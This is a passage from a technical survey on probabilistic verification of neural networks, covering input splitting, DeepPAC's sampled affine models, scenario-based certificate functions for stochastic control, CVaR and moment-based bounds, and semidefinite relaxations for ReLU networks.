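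Input splitting is the better choice for a network with five inputs, but it does poorly on images, because halving each of a digit's 784 pixels once gives 2⁷⁸⁴ boxes. Splitting on neurons avoids this, but some networks from a 2025 verification competition were still too large for the graphics card's memory. A semidefinite method, of a type covered in a later section, ran out of memory on every digit and photograph network.

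In these experiments, BaB-prob also lost its advantage of having no sampling error. Each branch involves several affine inequalities at once, and their joint probability is slow to calculate for hundreds of inputs, so Wang and Tsiotras estimated it from 100,000 random samples. They report a confidence above 99.99% for more than 99.5% of the verdicts. That confidence is approximate, because the formula uses estimated variances rather than true ones, and the algorithm checks repeatedly and stops when the result looks good enough. A zero-failure test with ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.0001 takes only 180 runs of the network, whatever its size. With exact branch probabilities, BaB-prob would give a verdict without δ, which no sampling test can do.

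### Splitting the input into boxes

With only a few inputs, boxes are attractive because their probabilities are easy to calculate exactly. For independent Gaussian inputs, the probability of a box is a product of one-dimensional probabilities, and the same method works for correlated Gaussian inputs if the boxes are rotated. In *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) search for large boxes whose inputs are all safe or all unsafe. The total probability of the safe boxes is a lower bound on the probability of a safe output, and one minus the total for the unsafe boxes is an upper bound.

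The search starts with one box that contains more than 99.999% of the inputs. At each step, it takes the undecided box with the highest probability and runs the network on random points inside. If it finds both safe and unsafe points, it favours those near the boundary between them. A regression tree, which repeatedly cuts the data along one input at a time, then divides the box with cuts that follow this boundary. CROWN checks whether each new box is entirely safe or entirely unsafe. The samples affect only where the cuts fall, so the bounds need no δ.

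Li and colleagues tested nine ACAS Xu networks, each with five inputs and six layers of 50 neurons. Their method took between 47 seconds and six and a half minutes per network and left a gap of 1.5% to 7.6% between the upper and lower bounds. ProbStar, an earlier method limited to ReLU networks, left gaps of 4.6% to 12% and usually took longer, although it ran on a CPU and the new method ran on a GPU. A basic branch-and-bound method that always halves the longest side did not finish any of the nine within two hours. Li and colleagues chose their settings by trying 250 combinations on one of the nine networks, and that network had the smallest gap.

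The lower bounds certify risk levels between 1.5% and 8.7%. A sampling test could certify the 1.5% level with about 750 runs and δ = 0.00001, if none of the runs failed. The boxes are more informative when a network fails. For one of the nine networks, they prove that at least 2.8% of inputs give an unsafe output.

Accuracy drops quickly as inputs are added. On controllers for landing a rocket, with nine inputs and five hidden layers of 20 neurons, the gaps were between 8% and 65%, after 13 to 34 seconds. The gaps were this wide partly because Li and colleagues stopped splitting boxes with a probability below 0.001, compared with 0.00001 for the aircraft networks. A lower threshold would narrow the gaps, but they acknowledge that the number of boxes needed can still grow exponentially with the number of inputs.

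## Fitting a function by a sampled linear program

PROVEN's affine bounds hold for every input in the noise box, but they require the network's weights and loosen quickly with depth. Fitting an affine function to sampled outputs only requires running the network. Finding the best fit is a convex problem for every network, because the fitted function is linear in its coefficients. The same property lets us fit the last layer of a neural network that serves as a safety proof for a control system.

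### An affine model of the scores

Li, Sun and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Practical Robustness Analysis for DNNs based on PAC-Model Learning*, introduced a method called DeepPAC for classifiers under uniform noise in a box of radius R around a clean input x̄. For the correct class k and a rival class j, it uses the score difference

Δⱼ(x) = fⱼ(x) − fₖ(x),

which is the margin with its sign reversed. The network classifies x correctly when every Δⱼ(x) is negative. DeepPAC draws N noisy inputs xᵢ and fits an affine model to each score difference by solving

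minimise λ subject to −λ ≤ cⱼ₀ + cⱼᵀxᵢ − Δⱼ(xᵢ) ≤ λ, for every sample i and every rival class j,

with fixed limits on the size of the coefficients. Here λ is the largest error of the models on the samples. Since xᵢ and Δⱼ(xᵢ) are known numbers, every constraint is linear in the unknowns cⱼ₀, cⱼ and λ. With enough samples, the scenario theorem guarantees that the error on a new noisy input exceeds λ with probability at most ε.

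The next step is to find the highest value of each model over the whole box. This needs no solver. Each input entry moves up by R if its coefficient is positive and down by R otherwise, which gives

cⱼ₀ + cⱼᵀx̄ + R‖cⱼ‖₁.

If this value plus λ is negative for every rival class, DeepPAC certifies the network. If not, the corner of the box where the maximum occurs may be a misclassified input, and running the network on it once will show whether it is.

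Li, Sun and colleagues illustrate the method with a network that has two inputs, two hidden neurons and two classes. The noise box runs from −1 to 1 in both directions, ε is 0.01 and δ is 0.001. Fitting the four unknowns requires 2,182 samples, and the fitted model is −22.41 + 2.80x₁ − 9.10x₂ with λ = 9.82. The model's maximum over the box is −10.51, at the corner (1, −1), and adding λ gives −0.69, so the network passes.

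### From 1.4 million samples to 1,582

For m inputs and n classes, the linear program has (m + 1)(n − 1) + 1 unknowns. For a digit classifier with 784 pixels and ten classes, this is 785 × 9 + 1 = 7,066 unknowns. At ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.001, the simple condition from the section on sampling then requires about 1.4 million samples. The exact formula roughly halves this number, but each sample adds 18 constraints. Even with ε = 0.4, which is useless in practice, Li, Sun and colleagues ran out of memory at 10 gigabytes.

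They reduce the problem in three ways. The first is to fit each rival class separately, fix all the coefficients, and then draw a fresh batch of samples to determine a common λ. Given the earlier samples, λ is the only unknown in this last step, and it equals the largest error on the fresh batch.

The second is called focused learning. It fits a rough model to a first batch by linear programming or ordinary least squares. It then fixes all the coefficients except those with the largest absolute values, and refits those on a second batch.

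For large photographs, even the rough model has too many coefficients. The third technique therefore starts with a grid of 32 × 32 squares, each 7 pixels wide, in which the pixels in each square share one coefficient per colour. It then splits each of the most influential quarter of the squares into four and refits the model, repeating this for six rounds of 20,000 samples.

| Fit for a digit classifier | Unknowns | Samples (simple condition) |
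|---|---|---|
| All rival classes together | 7,066 | 1,414,582 |
| One rival class | 786 | 158,582 |
| One rival class, 32 key coefficients | 33 | 7,982 |
| Only λ, coefficients fixed | 1 | 1,582 |

The guarantee depends only on the last row, as in a held-out test, so the earlier batches can be of any size. The exact one-variable formula reduces the sample count in that row to 688.

### PAC-model robustness

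Li, Sun and colleagues call a network PAC-model robust in a box if some affine model has two properties. With probability at least 1 − ε, its error on a random input is at most λ for every rival class. The model plus λ is also negative for every input in the box.

This implies the ordinary probabilistic property. Whenever the error is at most λ, the true score difference Δⱼ(X) is at most the model's value plus λ, which is negative. This holds for all rival classes at once with probability at least 1 − ε, and the network then classifies X correctly. If the samples establish the first property with confidence 1 − δ, the ordinary property holds with the same confidence.

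The two properties are almost equivalent under the definition Li, Sun and colleagues use, although they describe the new one as stronger. Suppose the network is correct with probability above 1 − ε. A constant function is affine, so we can take −C as the model for every class, with λ slightly below C. The model plus λ is then just below zero everywhere. For a large C, the error exceeds λ only when the network misclassifies the input or comes extremely close to doing so. The network is therefore also PAC-model robust, if the limits on the coefficients allow such a constant.

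DeepPAC is stricter because it chooses the model with the smallest error. Consider a network with one input and a margin of 0.1 + ReLU(x), which is never below 0.1. For x between −R and R, the best affine fit to this margin is 0.1 + R/4 + x/2, with an error of R/4. Subtracting the error and taking the lowest value gives 0.1 − R/2, so DeepPAC rejects this safe network once R exceeds 0.2. At R = 1, its bound is −0.4, while the constant 0.6 has a larger error of 0.5 but gives a bound of 0.1, which certifies the network.

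No affine model can certify a higher margin than the smallest sampled one, because each sampled margin is at least the model's value at that sample minus λ, and so at least the lowest such value in the box. For random noise, DeepPAC's extra strictness therefore has no benefit over the zero-failure test.

The affine fit is more useful as an estimate of worst-case robustness, because it is evaluated at a corner of the box that random samples never reach. With 784 equal coefficients, the model's value at that corner is about 48 standard deviations from its mean under uniform noise. The estimate will be good if the network is close to affine throughout the box, but the samples cannot guarantee that it is. In 784 dimensions, a smaller box with 99.4% of the radius contains only 1% of the volume, so at ε = 0.01 the network could misclassify every input in the smaller box and still satisfy the definition.

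### Tests against PROVERO and ERAN

The experiments cover 20 networks with 45,000 to 58 million parameters. Twelve classify digits, six classify small photographs, and two classify images from ImageNet, a collection of larger photographs in 1,000 classes. Li, Sun and colleagues compared DeepPAC with two verification programs, ERAN and PROVERO. ERAN computes a region that contains every possible output, so any radius it certifies is valid in the worst case, though often small. PROVERO uses random sampling.

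*Scalable Quantitative Verification For Deep Neural Networks* (Baluta, Chua and colleagues, 2020) presents PROVERO, which tests whether the share of misclassified inputs in a region is below a threshold. With a threshold of 10%, a tolerance of 0.1 percentage points and δ = 0.01, estimating the share directly would take more than 55 million runs. PROVERO starts with easier tests, such as whether the share is far above the threshold, and tests values closer to the threshold only if these are inconclusive. If the true share is 30%, it rejects the network after 4,246 runs. Passing only rules out shares above the threshold plus the tolerance. In the robustness experiments both were 0.1%, so a network that passed could still misclassify up to 0.2% of the inputs in the region.

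For twelve networks that classify digits, Li, Sun and colleagues searched for the largest radius that each method accepted, with ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.001. DeepPAC's radii mostly fell between ERAN's and the smallest radius at which a PGD attack succeeded, an interval that also contains the true worst-case radius. PROVERO usually gave a radius above 100 on the 255-step pixel scale, well above the smallest radius at which the attack succeeded. The pattern held for 100 small photographs on three networks, where ERAN could rarely certify a radius of 4 or more.

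Li, Sun and colleagues conclude that DeepPAC is more precise than PROVERO. That is fair for worst-case robustness, but PROVERO measures robustness to random noise, and Baluta and colleagues warn against confusing the two. They also find that the largest radius PROVERO accepts correlates with the radius at which attacks succeed. For PGD attacks, the correlation was 0.69 on one digit network and 0.96 on another, so PROVERO can help to rank networks even though its radii are not worst-case radii.

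DeepPAC's radius, like PROVEN's, hardly depends on the accepted risk. On three residual networks for small photographs, raising the risk ε tenfold, from 0.01 to 0.1, never changed the radius by more than one pixel step. Li, Sun and colleagues see this as a sign that the affine model fits well. The size of the first batch matters more. Cutting it from 20,000 samples to 5,000 reduced one radius from 16 to 13.

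The ImageNet tests used two 50-layer networks, both trained against attacks, at a radius of 4 pixel steps. On a ten-class version of the dataset, DeepPAC certified 30 of 50 images for one network and 29 for the other, taking about 29 minutes per image. With all 1,000 classes, it certified 10 and 6 images, taking about 13 minutes per image. The 1,000-class tests were faster because DeepPAC fitted a single model to the difference between the correct class's score and the highest rival score. However, this difference is less linear and so harder to fit.

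Each ImageNet certificate used 121,600 samples, while PROVERO averaged more than 720,000 on two other ImageNet networks. A certificate against random noise can take far fewer, since the zero-failure test needs only 688 runs at ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.001. That test would probably have certified most of the images in the ten-class version that DeepPAC failed to certify, because even the PGD attack found only one misclassified input per network.

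The fitted model is most useful when certification fails. Li, Sun and colleagues applied DeepPAC to Baidu's commercial image-recognition service, using only the scores it returned. For a photograph of a dandelion and a radius of 5 pixel steps, the certificate failed after 49,600 samples. The candidate input from the model was a real failure, which the service labelled "sky" with a score of 0.79, against 0.62 for "dandelion". *TrajPAC* (2023) extends the method to networks that predict where pedestrians will walk, and likewise uses the affine model to explain the predictions.

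### How the bound loosens with noise

Anderson and Sojoudi compared DeepPAC with the smallest sampled margin on a small ReLU network with two inputs and two classes. They used ten clean inputs, ε = 0.1, δ = 0.00001 and noise radii from 0.1 to 1. On this network, DeepPAC has four unknowns and needs 311 samples, while the smallest sampled margin has one unknown and needs 251. The two bounds were close at small radii, but the gap widened as the radius grew. At radius 0.4, the smallest sampled margin certified the network on average, but DeepPAC did not.

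Anderson and Sojoudi explain that an affine function cannot follow the bends of the margin over a large region. In the ReLU example above, the fitting error grows in proportion to the radius. On the same samples, DeepPAC's bound cannot exceed the smallest sampled margin, so the direction of the result could be known in advance, and the experiment measures how much is lost. The experiment has only two inputs, and the loss is probably larger for images, because their many pixels put the corners of the box much further from typical samples.

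### A network as a proof of safety

In DeepPAC, the network is the object under test. In work on control systems, a second network can serve as the proof. Kong, Escobar and colleagues (2026), in *Training with Hard Constraints*, study systems whose state x changes continuously under a controller and random disturbances:

dx = f(x, π(x)) dt + g(x) dw.

Here π is the controller, f gives the average direction of movement, w is Brownian motion (continuous random noise) and g sets the strength of the noise. The system should reach a goal set before it enters an unsafe set. The proof is a function V of the state, called a certificate function, that meets four conditions for some number β:

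1. V is at least 0 everywhere.
2. V is at most 1 on the set of starting states.
3. V is at least β on the unsafe set.
4. Outside the goal and unsafe sets, V decreases on average.

The average rate of change of V is

G[V](x) = Σ fᵢ ∂V/∂xᵢ + ½ Σ (ggᵀ)ᵢⱼ ∂²V/∂xᵢ∂xⱼ,

so the fourth condition is G[V](x) < 0. Together, the conditions guarantee that the system reaches the goal safely with probability at least 1 − 1/β. To see why, let q be the probability that it enters the unsafe set first. Since V starts at 1 or less and decreases on average, its expected value when the system reaches either set is at most 1. But V is then at least β with probability q and never negative, so qβ ≤ 1. The steady decrease also prevents the system from wandering forever without reaching either set. A guarantee of 95% requires β = 20.

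### Fitting only the last layer

Kong and colleagues first train a network V by ordinary methods. They then freeze all its layers except the last, which is linear. The frozen layers turn each state into a list of features φⱼ(x), and

V(x) = Σ θⱼφⱼ(x),

where the θⱼ are the weights of the last layer. Derivatives of a weighted sum are weighted sums of derivatives, so G[V](x) is also linear in θ. (The hidden layers use smooth activations because G[V] contains second derivatives, which ReLU networks lack at their bends.) At a sampled state, all four conditions become linear inequalities in θ and β. Maximising β subject to these inequalities is a linear program, to which the scenario theorem applies.

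The number of unknowns depends on the width of the last hidden layer, not on the number of state variables. With 16 neurons there are 18 unknowns (16 weights, a bias and β). For N = 100,000 and δ = 10⁻⁹, Kong and colleagues report ε = 0.056%, which agrees with the exact formula for 18 unknowns. Their version of the theorem uses the simple condition and omits β from the count, which makes little difference here.

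The refit was necessary in their experiments. When they kept the pre-trained weights and optimised only β, every example had at least one sampled state that violated a condition.

If the earlier layers or the controller were also unknowns, the program would no longer be convex, but a test on fresh states would still give a guarantee. With a million fresh states, no violations and δ = 10⁻⁹, the risk level is 0.002%. *Data-Driven Certificate Synthesis* (2025) trains all the layers and samples whole trajectories instead of single states. It bases its guarantee on a compression set, which plays the same role as the support sub-samples described earlier.

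### What the violating region leaves open

The scenario theorem guarantees that the four conditions hold except on a region with probability at most ε under the sampling distribution, but the proof of safety requires them to hold everywhere. The risk level ε therefore gives no bound on how many trajectories fail. Suppose a state moves without noise along a line of length 1 towards a goal at the far end, and the controller pushes it back on a stretch of length 0.0005. A function V that falls steadily towards the goal breaks the fourth condition on only 0.05% of the line, yet the state never reaches the goal.

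As with reachable sets, a region with a tiny probability can be wide when there are many state variables. In the ten-dimensional example of Kong and colleagues, each variable runs from −100 to 100 and the goal set covers −25 to 25 in each. With a million samples, ε is 0.013%. A cube from −42 to 42, excluding the goal set, has a probability of about 0.012% under their sampling distribution. The guarantee therefore allows the fourth condition to fail throughout a shell 17 units thick around the goal, which every trajectory has to cross.

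The sampling distribution also matters. The starting states fill only about one part in 10¹³ of the ten-dimensional space, so uniform sampling would practically never test the second condition. Kong and colleagues draw 10% of the samples from each of the starting, goal and unsafe sets, and the rest from elsewhere. Because the starting set gets a tenth of the samples, the conditions can fail on up to 10ε, or 0.13%, of its states.

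Kong and colleagues acknowledge the gap. They claim the bound 1 − 1/β only if the conditions also hold in the violating region, and present the method as a way to check systems too large for exact proofs. *PAC One-Step Safety Certification for Black-Box Discrete-Time Stochastic Systems* (2025) claims only that, for most states, the next state is safe with high probability. Samples can fully support this more limited claim. The paper also favours functions that are linear in their parameters, because general networks require many more samples.

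### Comparison with hard bounds

The other method of Kong and colleagues divides the state space into cells and computes bounds on V and G[V] that hold throughout each cell. The training loss adds up the worst possible violations over all cells, so a loss of zero proves that the conditions hold everywhere, with no violating region. During training, the method splits cells that still fail and merges neighbouring cells that pass by a wide margin.

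The table compares the two methods on a pendulum and on geometric Brownian motion, in which the noise grows in proportion to the state. The last-layer fits use a million samples and δ = 10⁻⁹.

| System | Hard bounds: time | Hard bounds: cells | Last layer: time | Last layer: ε |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum, 2 variables | 7 minutes | 9,227 | 30 s | 0.0056% |
| Brownian, 2 variables | 14 s | 607 | 92 s | 0.013% |
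| Brownian, 3 variables | 11 minutes | 7,319 | 93 s | 0.013% |
| Brownian, 4 variables | 71 minutes | 61,228 | 31 s | 0.0056% |
| Brownian, 5 variables | 32 hours | 342,208 | 31 s | 0.0056% |
| Brownian, 10 variables | Not attempted | – | 94 s | 0.013% |

The hard bounds prove the target success probability of 95%. The last-layer fits give 99.7% or more, but that figure holds only if the violating region is harmless. An earlier method, which trains first and then verifies, ran out of memory at three variables.

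Hard bounds can also be used to train the controller and the certificate function together. Kong and colleagues did this for four systems, including a tilt-rotor aircraft that has to change from near-hover to forward flight. The computation for the aircraft took about 23 hours and produced a proof that the controller succeeds with probability at least 95%. The last-layer method cannot adjust the controller, because the conditions are not linear in the controller's weights.

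A linear program can also be used without leaving a violating region. Lv, Wang and colleagues (2026) do this in *Ensuring Deployment-Time Safety of Neural Network Controlled Systems via Localized Certificate Repair*, for systems without random noise, when a new obstacle appears after the controller is in service. Their certificate function is at most zero on the starting states and positive on the obstacle, and the system can never move from a state where the function is zero or less to one where it is positive. Like Kong and colleagues, they freeze all but the last layer, but they impose the constraints on a regular grid around the obstacle instead of at random states. Each constraint includes a safety margin based on the grid spacing and on how fast the functions involved can change. If the constraints hold at every grid point, the original conditions also hold everywhere in between, so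 the guarantee has no ε or δ.

The linear program took between 8 and 15 seconds on four small benchmarks. It succeeded in seven of the twelve cases that Lv and colleagues tabulate, but never for the first obstacle on any benchmark. In the other five cases, they had to adjust the controller as well or retrain both networks near the obstacle, which took between 41 seconds and about 15 minutes in total. They list adjusting only the last layer as a limitation, because the frozen features may not suit a new obstacle. The grid also makes the method harder to apply to larger systems, because at a fixed spacing the number of points grows exponentially with the number of state variables.

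## Moments and tail averages in place of the exact probability

A sampling certificate needs samples of the noise that the network will be exposed to in use. Some users may have only the mean and covariance matrix from a sensor's data sheet. Many distributions share the same mean and covariance, so these do not determine the failure probability, but they do limit how large it can be. Methods for computing such limits often use conditional value-at-risk (CVaR), the average loss over the worst fraction ε of outcomes.

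### From a probability to a tail average

Let the loss L be the safety level with its sign reversed, so that an output is unsafe when L > 0. The chance constraint is then P(L > 0) ≤ ε. By the bound of Nemirovski and Shapiro from an earlier section, it holds if

E[max(0, 1 + L/t)] ≤ ε for some t > 0.

Multiplying both sides by t/ε and writing β for −t turns this into

β + E[max(0, L − β)]/ε ≤ 0.

The smallest value of the left-hand side over all β is CVaR_ε(L). For a continuous distribution, the minimising β is the loss that a fraction ε of outcomes exceed, and CVaR_ε(L) is the average loss over those outcomes. The condition CVaR_ε(L) ≤ 0 is stricter than the chance constraint because it requires the average loss in the worst fraction ε to be at most zero, rather than only the smallest loss there.

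In return, the condition is convex as long as the loss is convex in the unknowns θ for each fixed noise value. The left-hand side is then jointly convex in θ and β, and minimising over β leaves a convex function of θ. This holds for every noise distribution and every ε. However, when θ contains the weights of a multi-layer network, the loss is generally not convex in θ.

No other convex increasing function gives a better bound of this type. *Two-sided linear chance constraints and extensions* (2015) explains that such a function must be at least 1 at zero and never negative, so it lies above a line 1 + cz and therefore above max(0, 1 + cz). This maximum is the function used here, with t = 1/c. The exponential and squared functions that *Data-driven Decision Making with Probabilistic Guarantees (Part 1)* (2019) lists as alternatives can only give stricter conditions.

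The best bound on the probability can still give a smaller feasible set than necessary, even when the exact set is convex. For a single safety level, CVaR allows r only up to the average safety level in the worst fraction ε. For the toy network of the first section under uniform noise, this average is −0.1 + ε, while the exact limit is r̄(ε) = −0.1 + 2ε. CVaR therefore certifies the network only for risk levels of 10% or more, although the network fails only 5% of the time.

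The loss can be much greater when failures are rare but severe. Suppose the margin is 1 in 99.9% of cases and −M in the rest, and the user accepts a 1% risk of failure. The average margin over the worst 1% of cases is 0.9 − 0.1M, so the network fails the CVaR test once M exceeds 9, even though it fails ten times less often than the user allows. This strictness may be welcome for a physical system, where overshooting a limit by a metre is worse than by a centimetre, but a classifier's wrong answer is usually no worse when the margin is large.

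*Event Constrained Programming* (2025) reports that CVaR is often too conservative and gives considerably worse objective values than reformulations with binary variables, which take longer to solve. *Tightening CVaR Approximations via Scenario-Wise Scaling for Chance-Constrained Programming* (2026) attempts to reduce this gap.

Samples alone cannot certify a CVaR condition unless the loss has a known upper limit. An outcome too rare to appear among the samples may have a loss large enough to dominate the average. The zero-failure test avoids this problem because its result depends only on whether any sample fails, not on the size of the failure.

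### When only the mean and variance are known

Suppose the user knows the mean m and standard deviation σ of the loss and nothing else about its distribution. Let the worst fraction ε of outcomes have an average loss of m + d. The remaining outcomes must then average m − dε/(1 − ε), because the overall mean is m. The variance is at least the variance between these two groups, which is d²ε/(1 − ε). Hence d is at most σ√((1 − ε)/ε), and the highest possible CVaR is

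m + σ√((1 − ε)/ε).

A distribution with only two values reaches this limit. All the losses in its worst fraction are equal, so their average equals the smallest of them. The highest possible CVaR is therefore at most zero exactly when every distribution with this mean and variance satisfies the chance constraint, so using CVaR in this setting makes the requirement no stricter.

For the linear classifier from an earlier section, whose score θᵀX should be at least 1, the condition becomes

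μᵀθ − 1 ≥ √((1 − ε)/ε) ‖Σ^½θ‖.

This is the same kind of second-order cone constraint as for Gaussian noise, but it is convex for every ε between 0 and 1. At ε = 0.01 the factor in front of the norm is 9.95, compared with 2.33 for Gaussian noise. *Tutorials on Advanced Optimization Methods* (2020) gives an equivalent matrix form for any loss that is linear in the noise.

The table shows the lowest risk level at which each condition certifies the toy network.

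| Condition | Gaussian noise, standard deviation 0.3 | Uniform noise from −1 to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Exact chance constraint | 0.13% | 5% |
| CVaR, distribution known | 0.35% | 10% |
| Mean and variance only | 10% | 29% |

The high figures in the last row are unavoidable when the user knows only the mean and variance of the noise, because some noise with the same mean and variance as the Gaussian noise makes the network fail almost 10% of the time.

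### Quadratic constraints for ReLU networks

The mean and covariance of a nonlinear network's input do not determine those of its output. Fazlyab, Morari and Pappas (2019), in *Probabilistic Verification and Reachability Analysis of Neural Networks via Semidefinite Programming*, therefore begin with a region that probably contains the input. For n inputs with mean μ and covariance Σ, the squared distance

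q(X) = (X − μ)ᵀΣ⁻¹(X − μ)

averages n. Since it is never negative, it exceeds n/ε with probability at most ε. The ellipsoid q(x) ≤ n/ε thus contains the input with probability at least 1 − ε. If the network maps every point of this ellipsoid to a safe output, the output is safe with at least that probability.

For Gaussian noise, a smaller ellipsoid is enough. With two inputs and ε = 0.05, the limit on q falls from 40 to about 6.

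Checking every point of the ellipsoid is a nonconvex problem and NP-hard in general. Fazlyab and colleagues relax it by describing each neuron y = ReLU(z) through three relations, which together are equivalent to the ReLU:

y ≥ z, y ≥ 0, y² = zy.

They add a relation for each pair of neurons, (y₂ − y₁)² ≤ (y₂ − y₁)(z₂ − z₁), which holds because the ReLU's slope lies between 0 and 1. These relations are all linear or quadratic, so a safety proof can be a weighted sum of them.

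A single neuron shows how such a proof works. Let y = ReLU(x), and suppose the input region is x² ≤ k². The following identity holds for all numbers x, y and k:

2k(k − y) = (k² − x²) + 2(xy − y²) + (k − y)² + (x − y)².

The first term on the right is nonnegative inside the input region, the second is zero for a ReLU, and the others are squares. The left-hand side is therefore nonnegative, which proves y ≤ k.

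For larger networks, a computer searches for the weights in such an identity. A quadratic expression is a sum of squares exactly when its matrix of coefficients has no negative eigenvalues. The search is therefore a semidefinite program, a convex problem in which a matrix that depends linearly on the unknowns must satisfy this condition. The network's own weights are constants, so the program is convex for every ReLU network. The search may still fail to find a proof for a safe network, because a weighted sum of the relations is a weaker constraint than the relations themselves.

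Solving one such program gives the highest provable safety level for a fixed input ellipsoid. To find the lowest provable risk level, the user can bisect over the size of the ellipsoid, since a proof for a large ellipsoid also covers every smaller one with the same shape and centre. Fazlyab and colleagues leave out the details of this problem and concentrate on locating the output. They describe an output ellipsoid by ‖Ay + b‖ ≤ 1 and minimise −log det A, as in the smallest-ellipsoid problem for samples. The condition contains the square of A, but the Schur complement, a standard matrix identity, makes it linear in A and b.

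They tested networks with two inputs, two outputs and a single hidden layer of 10, 30 or 50 neurons with random weights. For Gaussian inputs, they plotted the 95% ellipses with 10,000 sampled outputs, but did not report coverage rates or running times. For deeper networks, the user can apply the method one layer at a time if no layer is wider than the one before and the weight matrices have full rank. Otherwise, all the layers go into one larger program. The pairwise relations require much more computation as layers widen, and a layer of 1,024 neurons has more than half a million pairs. The growing number of pairs is probably why the semidefinite method in Wang and Tsiotras's comparison ran out of memory on every digit and photograph network.

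The ellipsoid is a second source of looseness, even for affine networks, because it has to contain the whole input, although only one direction matters for a single safety level. With 784 inputs and ε = 0.05, the lowest safety level over the ellipsoid for unknown noise is 125 standard deviations below the mean, compared with only 4.36 for the two-group argument above, which uses the same information. Even for Gaussian noise, the ellipsoid gives about 29 standard deviations, compared with an exact value of 1.64.

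### Verification with worst-case CVaR

*Distributionally Robust Safety Verification of Neural Networks via Worst-Case CVaR* (Kishida, 2025) replaces the ellipsoid with a condition on tail averages. The method assumes the user knows the input's mean and covariance exactly, and it covers every distribution with those moments. It uses the same quadratic relations for the neurons.

The first ingredient is a way to compute the highest possible CVaR of a quadratic function q(x) of the input. Kishida takes it from earlier work on robust optimisation:

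minimise β + E[N(X)]/ε over β and quadratic functions N,
subject to N(x) ≥ 0 and N(x) ≥ q(x) − β for every x.

The constraints make N an upper bound on max(0, q − β), the quantity inside the CVaR formula. The average of a quadratic function depends only on the mean and covariance, so the objective is the same for every distribution considered. Both constraints require a matrix to have no negative eigenvalues, so this is another semidefinite program.

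The program also uses the neuron relations to search for a proof that the output's loss is at most q(x) for every input x. Raising a loss can never lower its CVaR, so such a proof means the CVaR of the output's loss is at most that of q. If the highest CVaR of q over all distributions with the given moments is zero or less, the output is unsafe with probability at most ε under every such distribution.

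If the moments are exact, the guarantee involves no samples and no δ. In practice the moments usually come from data, and Kishida recommends also checking the CVaR on held-out data.

If q is the squared distance minus n/ε, the method gives the same ellipsoids as Fazlyab and colleagues' method. Kishida proves this and confirms it on a linear system with two state variables and a small neural controller. The example also shows how conservative the ellipsoids are. Each state variable has a standard deviation of 0.5, so for ε = 0.1 the input region is a disc of radius 2.24. Gaussian inputs would fall outside this disc about once in 22,000 draws, although ε = 0.1 allows one in ten.

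The advantage over an ellipsoid comes from choosing other functions q. For an affine network, q can be the loss itself, which reduces the deduction in the 784-input example from 125 standard deviations to 4.36. Kishida normally fixes the input condition in advance, but q, N, β and the weights on the neuron relations all enter the constraints linearly. One semidefinite program could therefore optimise them together, though it would have more variables.

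Kishida also tried the method on a classifier for small images of digits, with 64 inputs, 32 hidden neurons and a test accuracy of 98%. The random input had the mean and covariance of all the images of a 6, so it represented variation in handwriting rather than noise on one image. With ε = 0.2, Kishida sampled inputs from six distributions with these moments. The network correctly classified every uniform and normal sample, between 97% and 99% of the samples from three skewed distributions, and 94.3% of those from the heavy-tailed Student's t distribution. For the Student's t distribution, the smallest margin averaged −0.09 over the worst fifth of samples.

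In the last result, the error rate of 5.7% is well within the accepted 20%, but the negative average violates a CVaR condition on the smallest margin. Kishida's condition treats each rival class separately, so this average does not strictly contradict the certificate. However, the condition as printed has the wrong sign, so a network that always gave the correct class the lowest score would satisfy it. The experiment is therefore better evidence of how the network behaves under six distributions than of what the method can certify.

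### Several candidate distributions

An uncertain distribution can be described by known moments or by a finite list of q candidate distributions. The list allows sampling. As described earlier, Anderson and Sojoudi fit one enclosing set per candidate, each with confidence parameter δ/q, and take the union of the sets.

If the true distribution is one fixed member of the list, dividing δ is unnecessary. The union contains the true distribution's set, and the other sets can only enlarge it, so the union can be wrong only if the true distribution's set is wrong. The same argument applies to the lowest safety level over all the candidates. With ε = 0.001 and δ = 0.00001, 11,508 samples per candidate are enough.

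Dividing δ by q gives a stronger result, because all q guarantees then hold at once with confidence 1 − δ. This matters if the noise switches between candidates, for example between day and night. The failure probability of any mixture is a weighted average of the candidates' failure probabilities, so it is also at most ε. With ten candidates, the division raises the number of samples needed for each from 11,508 to 13,809.

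The true distribution may also lie near the sampled data without being on any list. A Wasserstein ball contains every distribution that can be formed from the sampled one by moving its probability a limited average distance. Requiring the chance constraint to hold for every distribution in the ball generally gives a nonconvex problem. *On Approximations of Data-Driven Chance Constrained Programs over Wasserstein Balls* (2022) shows that every convex subset of the feasible region is contained in a member of a family of such subsets, each defined by N weights between 0 and 1, one for each sample. The worst-case CVaR condition is the member with all weights equal to 1, so other weights may be less conservative for a particular problem.

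### Searching for the worst noise distribution

A user may know only that the noise changes each pixel by at most some radius. For this case, *Non-Parametric Probabilistic Robustness* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) defines robustness as the lowest probability of a correct answer over a set of allowed noise distributions. This value lies between worst-case robustness and robustness to any one distribution in the set. If the set contains every distribution within the radius, the value equals worst-case robustness, because the noise can always take the most harmful value, so the measure depends on which distributions the user excludes.

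Wang and colleagues allow mixtures of a few Gaussian distributions. They generate the noise at low resolution, enlarge it to the size of the image and squash it to stay within the radius. They train a small neural network to produce a mixture that lowers the classifier's margin on training images. They then measure the classifier's accuracy on test images with noise from the trained mixture.

With a perturbation radius of 16/255, a ResNet-18 stayed correct for 97.2% of uniform perturbations and 76.3% of perturbations from the trained mixture, counting only CIFAR-10 images that it classifies correctly without noise. A strong attack succeeded on all of these images.

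Apart from sampling error, Wang and colleagues' estimate can only overstate the quantity they define, because their search may miss a worse noise distribution. Their results show that it did miss one. Allowing the noise to depend on the image and its label cannot raise the true value, yet it raised the estimate from 73.3% to 76.3%. The estimate was 64.9% when the noise could depend only on the label. Wang and colleagues call the estimate conservative, and it is lower than the figure for uniform noise, but a proved lower bound needs a different method, such as PROVEN's for independent, zero-mean noise.

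### Training with a chance constraint

The methods so far take a trained network as given. Robey, Chamon and colleagues (2022), in *Probabilistically Robust Learning*, put the chance constraint into the training itself. Ordinary training minimises the average loss on clean examples, and adversarial training minimises the loss under the worst perturbation of each example. Robey and colleagues instead minimise, averaged over the examples, the smallest number u for which

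P(loss under a random perturbation ≤ u) ≥ 1 − ε.

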